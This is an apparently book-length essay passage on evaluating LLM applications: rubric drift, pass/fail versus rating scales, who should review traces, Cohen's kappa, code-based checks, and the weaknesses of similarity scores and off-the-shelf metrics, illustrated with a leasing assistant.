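The word "completely" matters in that conclusion because the study shows that people revise their criteria, not that they should start without any. Eight of the nine participants were pleased that EvalGen suggested criteria they wanted, and six of those eight had not yet graded any outputs when the suggestions appeared. Participants typically deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria. Grading first didn't prevent drift, since one of the two participants who did so was among the five whose standards changed.

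The task may also have exaggerated the drift. The researchers gave participants an unfamiliar job with no customers, so the participants had little reason to hold firm views about hashtags. A leasing agent with ten years' experience might revise less, although experts can be inconsistent too. The hamel.dev field guide quotes Phillip Carter, who worked on a database query assistant at the software company Honeycomb and realised while reviewing outputs that he had judged some edge cases inconsistently. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people rating AI-generated research ideas changed their standards between two waves of rating.

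Husain and Shankar also argue that writing a detailed rubric first makes reviewers focus on its items and overlook everything else. This is plausible, but the EvalGen study didn't test it. Researchers could test it by giving one group of reviewers a rubric and another group blank notes, then comparing the failures each group finds in the same traces.

Some standards don't depend on the outputs. The landlord's 25-kilogram limit on dogs and the law on guide dogs both existed before anyone built the assistant. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that researchers who use model judges define the concept they want to measure and then draw on earlier expert work for the criteria. This helps when several groups need to measure the same thing. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering automated scoring, accepts that criteria should come from the data but argues that scoring also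 needs rules that cover every input, including cases where two criteria conflict.

So drift is a good reason to revise a rubric but a weak reason not to write one. Shankar and colleagues compare drift to the way teachers update their marking schemes as they see common mistakes, and those teachers already have a scheme when they start. The leasing agent could begin with a short list of rules the landlord has already settled, write free notes on everything else, and add to the list as she reads.

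Each time the reviewer adds a rule, she has to reread the traces she has already reviewed. Suppose she realises at trace 40 that the assistant should mention the pet policy before offering a tour, and finds six more failures of this kind in the next sixty traces. If she doesn't reread the first 39, she will report 7 failures in 100, although the rate in the last sixty was 10%. When she applies the rule to every trace next month, the product will seem to have got worse even if it hasn't changed.

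### Pass or fail, or one to five

Husain and Shankar recommend that each verdict be a pass or a fail. They argue that reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and pick the middle of the scale to avoid a decision. A team eventually has to decide whether to fix something, and a score of 3.4 only delays that decision. Reviewers put the detail in the written note. To track gradual progress, Husain and Shankar suggest asking several narrow questions, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer, instead of giving a single accuracy score.

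They also say that detecting a difference takes more examples with a 1–5 scale than with pass/fail. This holds only if the ratings are noisy. If the scale is reliable, pass/fail takes more examples because it discards information. For scores that follow a bell curve, splitting them at the middle keeps about 64% of the information about a small shift in the average, so a team would need over 50% more examples. Pass/fail also treats a slightly long reply and a double booking alike if both fail. One EvalGen participant wanted "a spectrum of failure", with some criteria that must always pass and others that may sometimes fail.

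Measured agreement between reviewers doesn't settle whether two options are better than more. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people marked answers to Brazilian university entrance questions against yes/no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 items. In *UDHRBench* (2026), two annotators rated answers about human rights as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and agreed on 81.9% of 270. People who choose between two options agree more often by chance, so the raw percentages can't be compared directly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for the exam answers, where chance would have produced about 69% agreement, and 0.80 for the human rights answers, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the apparent advantage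 of two options nearly disappears.

Annotators can also agree closely on a five-point scale when their ratings barely distinguish one output from another. The annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) rated a model's summaries of legal reasoning from 1 to 5, and on every quality they scored, at least 89% of their ratings were within a point of each other. But most items got the same rating, near the top of the scale, so there was little room to disagree.

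In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The averaged human scores were highly reliable on all three scales. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. The study didn't test pass/fail, but it cites earlier work on human ratings of generated text that found finer scales gave more consistent results than coarse or binary ones. That finding counts against Husain and Shankar's advice, although averaging scores from a panel of twelve reduces noise that would remain in a single leasing agent's scores.

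The better evidence for their view concerns narrow questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work by Mallinar and colleagues in which splitting broad rating scales into specific yes/no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters. In *EuroExec* (2026), people judging models' answers to business decisions agreed more on a checklist than on rubric scores or preference rankings. The checklist allowed "partial" as an answer, and evaluators seldom split between yes and no. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) reports much higher agreement on AI-written medical notes than an earlier study that counted errors, though the two used different data.

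All of these changed the question as well as the number of possible answers, and none compared one overall pass/fail with one overall 1–5 rating of the same outputs. They support asking "Did the assistant book the date she requested?" instead of "How good was this conversation?" Allowing "partly" as an answer may not matter much. For error analysis, pass/fail with a note is a sensible default because it's quick. A team that cares about severity can record it once for each failure mode, without scoring every trace.

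### What the review screen should show

The leasing agent can only write notes on what she sees, and Nurture Boss's formatting problem shows how a screen can hide a failure. If the trace viewer turns formatting codes into bold type and links, she can't tell that the renter saw asterisks and square brackets. The hamel.dev guide recommends showing each output as its recipient would see it, so a text message should look as it does on a phone and an email should look like an email.

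The guide also recommends putting everything she needs on one screen, with less important details hidden until she opens them. Nurture Boss's own viewer hides the system prompt by default, which is sensible because the prompt hardly changes between traces. Hiding the tool calls is riskier. The only sign of the Californian's double booking was a second call to the booking tool, and a reader who saw only the messages would have thought the assistant had moved the tour. With the calendar beside the conversation, she would see both bookings.

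Some traces are too long to read in full. For an answer about a long contract, the guide suggests building a tool that pulls out the relevant clauses and links each one to its original page. A domain expert has to check that the tool picks the right clauses, because a reviewer who sees only those clauses is unlikely to notice if the tool left one out.

Other features mainly save effort: a box for notes beside each conversation, one-click verdicts, keyboard shortcuts, a progress count, and filters for channel and property. They also affect quality, because a reader who has to copy her notes into another program will probably write shorter ones. Husain says that teams with well-designed viewers improve their products ten times faster. He gives no measurements, and teams that build good viewers may well be quicker at other things too. But a team can build a simple viewer in hours with a coding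 assistant, so a much smaller benefit would still justify the work.

EvalGen's users also couldn't add a criterion while grading. They had to finish the process and start again. Three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and several went back to change earlier grades, which the tool did allow. A screen for error analysis should let the reader add a category as soon as she needs one, and then show her again the traces she read before adding it.

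## Who should review: domain experts, product managers and engineers

So far a leasing agent has read the traces, but a company that builds leasing software may not employ one. Husain, who read the Nurture Boss traces, is a consultant. He could spot some errors, such as formatting codes in text messages, without knowing anything about apartments. Other errors required more knowledge. He could object to the virtual tour only because he happened to know that the building doesn't offer virtual tours.

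### What each reader notices

On Lenny's Podcast, Husain discussed the trace in which the assistant told a renter it had no one-bedroom flat with a study and offered nothing else. He failed it because the landlord bought the product to win tenants, and the assistant made no effort to keep this renter interested. He said a lot of people would pass the trace. An engineer reading the log would see that the lookup ran and that the reply matched the data. A leasing agent might point out that a small two-bedroom flat would have suited the renter.

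hamel.dev's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025) divides the work along these lines. Engineers catch retrieval and tool errors, while product managers catch confusing replies, missing features and expectations that the product didn't meet. Domain experts catch mistakes of substance, such as a wrong dose or a misread clause. This division comes from consulting experience, but there is some research behind the general idea.

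Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts and lay users in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria for judging a model's answers, and had five models write criteria for the same tasks. The experts wrote fact-based criteria to prevent misconceptions. The lay users cared more about usability and presentation, and the models' criteria were procedural checks tied to the immediate task. The study shows that background changes what people look for, but it included no product managers or engineers, so it doesn't confirm Husain and Shankar's particular split. The experts also wrote many of their criteria after seeing only the prompt, which supports starting with a short rubric if an expert writes it.

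*Prototyping with Prompts*, a 2024 study, reports on 13 workshops in which researchers observed a product manager, an engineer and a user-experience specialist designing a tool for writing marketing copy. In most sessions the product manager led the early discussion about who would use the tool and how they worked. However, the participants' roles were partly assigned, because the researchers had told the product managers beforehand to define metrics and assess output quality, and had asked the engineers to look for datasets.

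Even with these divisions, teams can start reviewing traces before an expert is available. In the hamel.dev guide, Husain lists problems he has found as an outsider in specialised fields, including assistants that don't ask a follow-up question when a request is obviously vague. An engineer can read fifty traces in an afternoon and fix such faults, as long as she leaves the specialist questions for an expert.

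### The case for one accountable reviewer

Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good, though colleagues can give their views. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) suggests a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or a customer service director for automated support. On the podcast, Husain said that "oftentimes, it is the product manager". Their reasons for having one decision-maker are speed, consistency and tacit knowledge, which are not equally convincing.

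Using a single reviewer does save time. At Husain's estimate of 30 seconds a trace, one person reads 100 traces in 50 minutes. If a second person reads them too, and the pair spend five minutes on each of 14 disagreements, the work takes four hours of staff time. A committee of five would need more than a day. Speed is therefore a good argument against a committee. It is a fairly weak argument against a second reader, because four hours is not much for a product with thousands of customers, but it gets stronger if the traces are long or the expert's time is expensive, as a surgeon's is.

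A single reviewer may still be inconsistent. Five of the nine EvalGen participants disagreed with their own earlier judgments within 40 minutes. When two reviewers disagree about a trace, the cause is often a badly worded definition, and a team with one reviewer loses that warning. The team can recover some of it by giving her thirty old traces after two weeks, with her original verdicts hidden, and counting how many she changes.

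The best-supported argument for having a domain expert as reviewer is that she has tacit knowledge, which she couldn't have written down in advance. This is also a reason against appointing a product manager who doesn't know the field, but it doesn't show that one expert is better than two.

What survives is the case for one person with the final say. She doesn't have to be the only reader.

### Where one person falls short

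Experts have blind spots. Szymanski and colleagues cite research on teaching in which experts designed strategies that didn't address what learners needed. A leasing agent who regularly uses the term "net effective rent" (the average monthly rent after accounting for any free weeks) may not notice that a renter doesn't understand what the assistant is saying. Someone outside the trade would notice, and the team might need that person only once every few months.

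Some products serve several professions. A hospital discharge summary, for example, covers a diagnosis, a list of drugs and instructions for care at home, and a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse could each find a different mistake in it. It would make more sense to let each of them make the final decision on their own subject than to narrow the product's scope, because the summary needs all three experts. In other cases, the scope may be the problem. The hamel.dev guide says that a product may be too broad if a team seems to need five experts to judge a single interaction.

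Husain and Shankar accept that multinational companies may need several reviewers. A model can translate a Japanese conversation for a manager in Texas, but he can't tell from the translation whether the assistant was rude. In their guide, they recommend a reviewer who knows both the language and the users' culture, and they would let that reviewer set the standard.

Their advice is hardest to apply when the product manager lacks domain knowledge. None of the participants in *Prototyping with Prompts* had built a generative AI application before, and every team asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to help explain how marketing work is done. One product manager remarked that the client approval process Bard described was far simpler than any he had dealt with. A colleague without that experience would have had little reason to doubt the answer, and would have been a poor judge of the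 finished tool.

### What people claim for product managers

In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain calls evals the most important new skill for product managers in 2025. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts Lenny's Podcast, says the heads of product at Anthropic and OpenAI have both told listeners something similar. His paraphrase refers to "product builders", which could equally mean engineers and designers.

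Product Growth's *How to Do AI Evals Step-by-Step with Real Production Data*, a newsletter's write-up of the *How to Master AI Evals* episode, goes further and argues that product managers, not engineers, should own error analysis. It calls giving the job to an intern a "terrible idea". It says product managers should also own the system prompt, or at least be deeply involved in writing it, because the prompt is in English and sets out how the product should behave. It endorses the screens some teams have built so that product managers can edit the live prompt themselves.

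Most of the people making these claims have something to sell. The same write-up opens with a discount link to Husain and Shankar's course, and Product Growth's *The PM's Role in AI Evals* reports that the course earns $900,000 per cohort. Product managers are among the customers, so telling them that evals are their job helps sell the course. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and gain when customers build products that work.

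If a product manager knows when the assistant should pass a renter to a human, she may as well write that instruction herself instead of explaining it to an engineer. Editing the live prompt is riskier, because a new sentence about pets can change how the model handles dates. Her edit should go through the same tests as a code change.

Aman Khan, who has worked on AI products at Spotify and the self-driving car company Cruise, prefers that product managers and engineers share ownership of evaluation. In his *How AI PMs and AI Engineers Collaborate on Evals*, the product manager defines what success means for the user, and the engineer works out how to measure it reliably. They label examples and write the model judge's instructions together. Khan advertises his paid course on the same page.

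His best evidence is that Cruise once deployed a driving model that had scored perfectly on its evals but made passengers carsick with its jerky movements, which nobody had thought to measure. But his sample instructions for a judge of refund conversations show what a product manager can miss. Both replies he gives as good examples promise the refund immediately, with no sign that anyone has checked whether the customer is entitled to one. A customer service director would probably have objected. He also has the judge give four scores from 0 to 5, which Husain and Shankar would advise against.

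There is very little research on whether product managers do this work, or how well. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft, but asked about their own use of AI tools. Among those who didn't manage other people, 73% used the tools to draft or refine documents and 52% to summarise them. Evaluating an AI product doesn't appear among the tasks reported. Of the 731 respondents who shared further data, 379 had studied computer science, so the technical gap between product managers and engineers at Microsoft may be narrower than the advice assumes.

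*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) addresses the right question, how teams find and fix failures in LLM applications, but draws on only five practitioners, some of them product managers. The 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed included no product managers. None of these studies compared what a product manager, an engineer and a domain expert found in the same traces. A company could make this comparison with fifty traces in an afternoon, and would learn more about who should review its product than from the published advice.

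### Measuring how far two reviewers agree

Suppose the leasing agent and the product manager each mark the same 100 traces pass or fail without talking to each other.

| | Leasing agent passes | Leasing agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Product manager passes** | 80 | 7 |
| **Product manager fails** | 7 | 6 |

They agree on 86 traces, which sounds good. But each of them passes 87% of what they read, so they would agree most of the time even if they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would pass a trace 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time, and both would fail it 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time. Agreement by chance would therefore be about 77.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is then:

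κ = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction for chance matters because a third reviewer who passed every trace without reading any would agree with the leasing agent 87 times, one more than the product manager did, but would have a kappa of zero.

In the table, the leasing agent and the product manager failed 20 traces between them, but they agreed on only six of those. With a kappa this low, a team that worked from the leasing agent's list would spend its month on rather different problems from a team that worked from the product manager's.

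Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common failures are. If the same pair read a batch with many more failures, they might both pass 43 traces, both fail 43 and disagree on the other 14, with each reviewer failing seven of them. Raw agreement would still be 86%, but kappa would rise to 0.72. So kappa from a random sample isn't comparable with kappa from a batch of complaints. A hundred traces also give only a rough estimate of kappa. For the pair in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.65.

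*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, recommends kappa, a measure of agreement, for pass/fail labels. Arize, which sells evaluation software, advises teams in *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment* to measure agreement between human reviewers before testing a model judge, because a judge is unlikely to agree with reviewers who disagree among themselves.

### Settling disagreements

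In the process described by the hamel.dev guide, reviewers label the same traces separately, then meet to discuss the ones they labeled differently. They ask which part of the written definition caused the disagreement and what rule would settle similar cases. Say the product manager passed a trace in which the assistant correctly booked a tour for the owner of a 30-kilogram dog, but the leasing agent failed it because the building wouldn't accept the dog. They might agree that the assistant must mention the pet policy whenever a customer mentions a pet. They would then add this rule to the definition, with the trace as an example, and relabel the other traces it affects.

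If reviewers still can't agree, a domain expert decides and writes down the reason. Khan also wants a tiebreaker named in advance and says this person is often the product manager or a subject expert. Arize mentions majority vote as an alternative. Voting seems fine for questions of tone, where nobody has special authority, but on a question about drug doses two product managers could outvote the pharmacist.

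The team should calculate kappa from the labels reviewers assigned before their meeting. Afterward they will agree about nearly everything, but that doesn't show whether they would agree when labeling new traces independently.

### Twelve weeks with a university team

Most of the advice above assumes that an expert is available and willing. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what can happen when a team has to borrow its experts. Szymanski joined a development team at a private American university from June to August 2025 and recorded 70.8 hours of observations. The team consisted of a project manager with a background in user experience, a technical lead and a software engineer. They were building InstructAI, a chatbot that gives lecturers advice on teaching. The experts were mainly consultants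 at the university's teaching centre, who advise lecturers in person.

The team first hoped to record real consultations, but decided against it because it might have damaged the lecturers' trust in the service. It staged a few conversations instead, but these produced too little material and took too long to clean. Then it built a simulator that played the part of a lecturer, and 18 paid experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues. That still wasn't enough to train a model, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style, which it had no time to check directly.

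The developers also drafted criteria for judging the chatbot, using published guidance on good teaching consultations, but found the draft too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft and compared the chatbot's answers with a model judge's scores. When the experts disagreed with a score, they clarified the wording or the scale. But they couldn't see how a new wording would change the scores, so they made only small edits. Some struggled to remember whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. One expert asked to see the criteria beforehand next time, and another wanted to edit them live and see the scores change.

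The team then asked experts to rate conversations using the finished criteria. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with a reason. This was so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had given them a fair idea of how the experts would judge. They may have been right, but Szymanski and colleagues do not report how well the two groups agreed. The team later adjusted the prompt until the judge's rankings came closer to the experts' and developers' assessments, so the prompt was based partly on the developers' guess at what experts would say.

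The simulator tired people too. One expert worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and managed two or three conversations before the questions began to repeat. Husain says on Lenny's Podcast that everyone who tries reading traces "immediately gets addicted to it", but his readers have a different task. They write short notes, while the university's experts were filling in ratings or typing out advice. Ownership may also matter, because a founder who finds a bug in her own product can fix it the same day, whereas an expert brought in to help just moves on to the next conversation.

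Some experts worried about how their knowledge would be used. One said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", and added that it was trying to take their job. The experts participated partly because they trusted colleagues at their own university, and they said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Commercial teams will probably find it harder to recruit experts. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and suggest agreements that limit reuse. A team that only needs verdicts on traces could promise not to train a model on them.

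The study covered one team at one institution. Because the observation ended before the chatbot went into use, the study can't show whether the experts' criteria led to better advice for lecturers.

### Paying outsiders to label

hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* calls outsourcing error analysis "usually a big mistake". Outside annotators don't know the product or its users well, so they tend to produce superficial labels. A contractor who reads "your virtual tour is all set", for example, has no reason to fail it. A company that sends its traces to a labelling firm because it is short of experts also loses what its own staff would have learned from reading them.

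Husain and Shankar allow some exceptions. Outsiders can handle mechanical tasks, such as identifying phone numbers, once the company has worked out the rules itself. They can also translate, since that takes language skills but little knowledge of the product. And a company without its own experts can hire them, as AnkiHub did when it had fourth-year medical students evaluate answers drawn from its medical material. The hamel.dev page doesn't count this as outsourcing, though that is partly a matter of definition. The practical difference is whether the developers hear the experts' reasons. The students were a good choice for study material because they resemble the users, but they would be a weaker choice for reviewing advice on treating patients.

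If an expert can spare only an hour, the same page suggests asking her to think aloud while she reads a handful of traces. The team hears what she checks and why, and can turn some of it into written rules. Contractors could then apply a settled rule to a thousand more traces, such as checking that each booking is for the date the customer requested. The team can check the contractors' work by mixing in fifty traces that the expert has already judged.

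## Code checks, text-similarity scores and off-the-shelf metrics

A short program could often do the work of a contractor who checks a thousand traces against one settled rule. Before building its own model judge, a team can use code checks, scores for similarity to a reference answer, or ready-made metrics from an evaluation vendor. Code checks are by far the most dependable of the three.

In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, Andrew Ng proposes a test that applies to all of these, which is to compare a metric's scores for two versions of a system with a skilled human's judgment. If the judge finds version A significantly better than version B, A should score significantly higher. If the judge finds them about equal, their scores should be similar. When the scores break either rule, Ng treats the metric as wrong and changes it. Nurture Boss could run this test on the versions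 of its assistant from before and after the team fixed its handling of dates.

### Two checks on one booking

Suppose a developer writes a test message asking for a tour "two weeks from now", sends it on 2 June and records 16 June as the correct date. Two code checks on the result might look like this, where an "assert" line makes the test fail if its condition is false.

```
# Outcome: what is in the calendar?
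bookings = calendar.find(phone=test_customer)
assert len(bookings) == 1
assert bookings[0].date == "2026-06-16"

# Form: did the model send a well-formed request?
request = json.loads(tool_call)
assert is_valid_date(request["date"])
```

If the assistant books 9 June, the outcome check fails but the form check passes, because 9 June is a valid date. The form check is still useful because it catches garbled requests that would produce no booking, and it works on live traffic, where nobody has recorded the right date.

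The hamel.dev guide says a team needs no human labels for a condition that code can test directly. The team still needs to test the check on examples that should pass and examples that should fail. The check can then fully replace human review for a condition like "exactly one booking, on 16 June", where a person reading the conversation would do worse. This only works if the team knows the correct result in advance and the software can look it up.

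The check replaces review of that one condition only. The woman could have a booking for 16 June and still arrive to find that the building bars her dog or that the leasing office is closed.

A check can also pass because the test is badly designed. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. If yesterday's test booking is still on the calendar, an assistant that does nothing today will pass. If every test calls for a booking, an assistant that books a tour for everyone who writes in will pass too. Anthropic guarded against a similar problem when it tested web search in Claude by including questions that the model should answer without searching. The leasing team could add a test customer who only asks about rent, and check that the calendar stays empty.

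Checks can also be too strict. Anthropic advises against requiring particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents often find other valid routes. It also describes an error in tasks written by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. The tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks.

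The outcome check for dates does well on Ng's test because it would clearly distinguish Nurture Boss's old assistant from the repaired one. But if two versions book equally well and one is curt with customers, they will get the same score, even though any leasing agent would prefer the more polite one. Ng accepts this limitation in an early metric. For a refund agent, he would first check only whether it calls the refund software correctly, and evaluate its message to the customer later.

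### How similarity scores count words

Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. Both compare an output with a reference answer. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output, and ROUGE-2 is the same for pairs of adjacent words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of ROUGE-L that takes the longest series of words appearing in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

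BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises outputs shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "Your tour is booked for Tuesday 16 June at 5.30 p.m."

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your tour is booked for Tuesday 9 June at 5.30 p.m." (wrong week) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
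| "We'll see you at half past five on 16 June." (correct) | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |

The reference has 11 words, counting "5.30" and "p.m." as one each. The wrong message shares 10 of these words and 8 of the 10 two-word sequences. With the shares for three- and four-word sequences included, its BLEU score is (10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8)^¼ ≈ 0.70. The correct message shares only "at", "16" and "June" with the reference. It has no three-word sequence in common with the reference, so that share is zero, which makes its whole BLEU score zero.

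BERTScore is meant to compare meanings. A language model called BERT turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The metric matches each word in the reference with the most similar word in the output and averages the similarities, which gives a recall R. Matching in the other direction gives a precision P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). This should give the correct message some credit for "half past five". But "9" and "16" are both numbers in the same place in the same sentence, so the wrong date probably lowers the score very little. Oliva, Correia and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025) that embeddings may even represent a sentence and its negation as similar.

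BERTScore's values also tend to fall within a narrow range. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which tests systems that continue stories, put BERTScore on a scale of 0 to 10 and compared it with the average score from three model judges. Across 32 configurations, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08, while the judges' scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), so BERTScore could still help rank the configurations. But a manager who sees it rise from 8.6 to 8.8 has little idea whether the change matters.

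### Whether the scores track human judgement

Much of the research on this question is old. The review by Oliva and colleagues includes a 2017 study in which word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but did badly at separating middling ones from good ones. In a 2020 study, translation metrics agreed less with human judgments when comparing the best systems. By 2022, people preferred news summaries written by GPT-3, an early LLM, while reference-based metrics tended to rank those summaries lower. Current models write far better than any of these systems, which probably makes the problem worse for a product team, because the two versions it wants to compare are usually both fairly good.

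*BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) comes close to running Ng's test. It scored 22 models on Arabic tasks, using BLEU for translation and ROUGE for everything else. SILMA-9B, a small model, ranked first. When three people rated every model's answers to 254 of the questions, it ranked 18th. The automated metrics had favoured SILMA-9B because its answers were short, like the reference answers. When the right answer was "Paris", SILMA-9B wrote only that, while other models wrote 25 words or more and scored lower. Averaged over the task categories, the correlation with human ratings was 0.11 for ROUGE, 0.13 for BLEU, 0.18 for BERTScore and 0.92 for a model judge.

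Arabic is a hard case for word matching, because "book" and "the book" are different written words. But results in English can be just as poor. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, compared several metrics with lawyers' scores for answers about contracts. On their company's own data, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore had correlations of 0.05 to 0.17 with the lawyers' scores for relevance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports agreement with human labels of 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for a model judge, though it deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted. It also found that repeating content could change a ROUGE score when the facts stayed the same.

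*BenGER* (2026) is an exception. Graders marked 45 solutions to German legal problems without knowing who had written them, and their marks correlated at 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE. A good solution to such a problem has to name particular statutes and doctrines, so shared wording may be a fair sign of shared content. A leasing assistant, however, can confirm a tour in many ways. Only the date has to match, and a code check tests that better.

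The hamel.dev guide advises against using similarity scores to judge outputs in most applications, but says they can help a team tune document search or check whether its invented test messages are too alike.

### What a ready-made metric computes

Vendors and open-source libraries offer scores for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, faithfulness and hallucination, usually by sending a standard prompt to a language model. Ragas, a widely used library for products that answer from retrieved documents, has slightly more elaborate metrics, and *QuIM-RAG* (2025) describes two of them. For faithfulness, a model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the retrieved text. The score is the fraction of claims that the text supports. For answer relevance, a model generates questions that the answer might be responding to, and the score is the similarity between their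 embeddings and that of the user's actual question.

Both metrics would probably miss the booking for the wrong week. The assistant said the tour was on 9 June, and the calendar software had confirmed that date, so the claim is faithful if the metric's input includes the tool results. A model that read the reply would guess a question about the time of a tour, which is close to what the woman asked. The faithfulness score might even drop because nothing in the retrieved text supports the harmless remark that the team looks forward to meeting her.

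### The charge of false confidence

The hamel.dev guide says generic metrics "waste time and create false confidence" when teams use them to measure quality. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) lists them first among common pitfalls and says most teams measure helpfulness, coherence and hallucination. Neither source gives data.

Enguehard and colleagues tested four metrics from DeepEval, another popular library, against the lawyers' scores. On the company's own data, the correlation for answer relevancy was 0.000, and none of the other three exceeded 0.08. The relevance metrics gave nearly every answer an almost perfect score. On the public contracts in the study, lawyers considered only 48% of the answers fully relevant, so a team that trusted the metrics would have greatly overestimated its product's quality.

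There are reasons to discount this somewhat. The study promotes its own method, which reached only 0.37 for relevance on the same company data. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Typically, over 90% of the answers were fully correct, which leaves little variation for any correctness metric to track. The study also compared DeepEval's faithfulness score with the lawyers' relevance scores, although a faithful answer can easily be irrelevant.

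*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several hallucination metrics with human labels on six sets of responses. One purpose-built consistency metric did no better on average than guessing. On two of the sets, it and another metric labelled every response a hallucination, which made them look accurate because most of those responses were hallucinated. The metrics also correlated weakly with each other, so two teams using different metrics could reach different conclusions about the same product. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, did best overall.

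Ragas has better evidence. Its developers reported 95% agreement with human annotators on faithfulness and 78% on answer relevance, according to *RAGXplain* (2025), though Oliva and colleagues object that there were only two annotators. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) ran the faithfulness metric with GPT-5.1, a much newer model, on 50 answers to questions from public datasets. The metric's scores correlated above 0.77 with each of two experts' scores. So a ready-made metric can measure faithfulness reasonably well when it uses a capable model. But some products fail mostly in other ways, as Nurture Boss's did.

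Even critics of these metrics accept that they can help a team find traces worth reading. A reviewer could start with the twenty answers that scored lowest for faithfulness that week. This works only if the scores vary, so it doesn't help when a metric gives nearly every answer full marks.

A company that runs five assistants may also want one score to compare them all, which measures of product-specific failure modes can't provide. But the same score can mean different things for different products. An assistant that writes two-sentence texts makes few claims and has few chances to be unfaithful, while a contract tool may make thirty claims in a page. A shared metric seems safer for tracking each product over time, with the same judge model throughout, than for ranking the products against each other.

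### Running Ng's test properly

Most of the studies above report correlations, but a good correlation doesn't guarantee that a metric passes Ng's test, as Brabant (2026) explains in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*. In the study, at the telecoms company Orange, two evaluators scored one system's answers to 96 business questions, and their scores were compared with metrics from four libraries. Hallucination and faithfulness metrics correlated weakly with the evaluators' scores, while some RAGChecker metrics correlated very strongly. METEOR, a word-matching metric from the 2000s, did surprisingly well.

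A metric can correlate with human scores and still be useless for choosing between systems. For example, a metric that measured only how hard each question is would correlate with human scores, because easy questions tend to get good answers, but it would give every system the same score. Brabant suspects that one of RAGChecker's retrieval metrics partly measures question difficulty. A team can reject a metric because its correlation is weak, but it needs answers from at least two systems to the same questions before it can accept one.

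Nurture Boss could do this with little effort by running its old and repaired assistants on the same fifty requests, having a leasing agent compare the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them, and checking whether each metric's scores match her judgments. A helpfulness score would probably fail this test, because both assistants are polite and both confirm a tour. Similarity to a reference answer might rise slightly because of the corrected dates, but a change in the assistant's phrasing could easily have a larger effect on the score.

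### Merging many checks into one number

A manager will eventually ask a team with a dozen checks for a single score. Averaging the results can hide changes the manager needs to know about. In this invented example, a new version of the leasing assistant gets better at dates but worse at two other things.

| Share of traces that pass | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Books the requested date | 50% | 90% |
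| No formatting codes in texts | 100% | 80% |
| Mentions the pet policy when relevant | 80% | 80% |
| Repeats the date before booking | 90% | 70% |
| **Average** | **80%** | **80%** |

A leasing agent would almost certainly prefer the new version, so the average fails Ng's test even though each check in it is sound. Weights could fix this case, but someone has to choose them, and a weighted average is harder to interpret. The hamel.dev guide describes a dashboard whose composite score rises from 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. Everyone is pleased, but the score doesn't show what improved for users.

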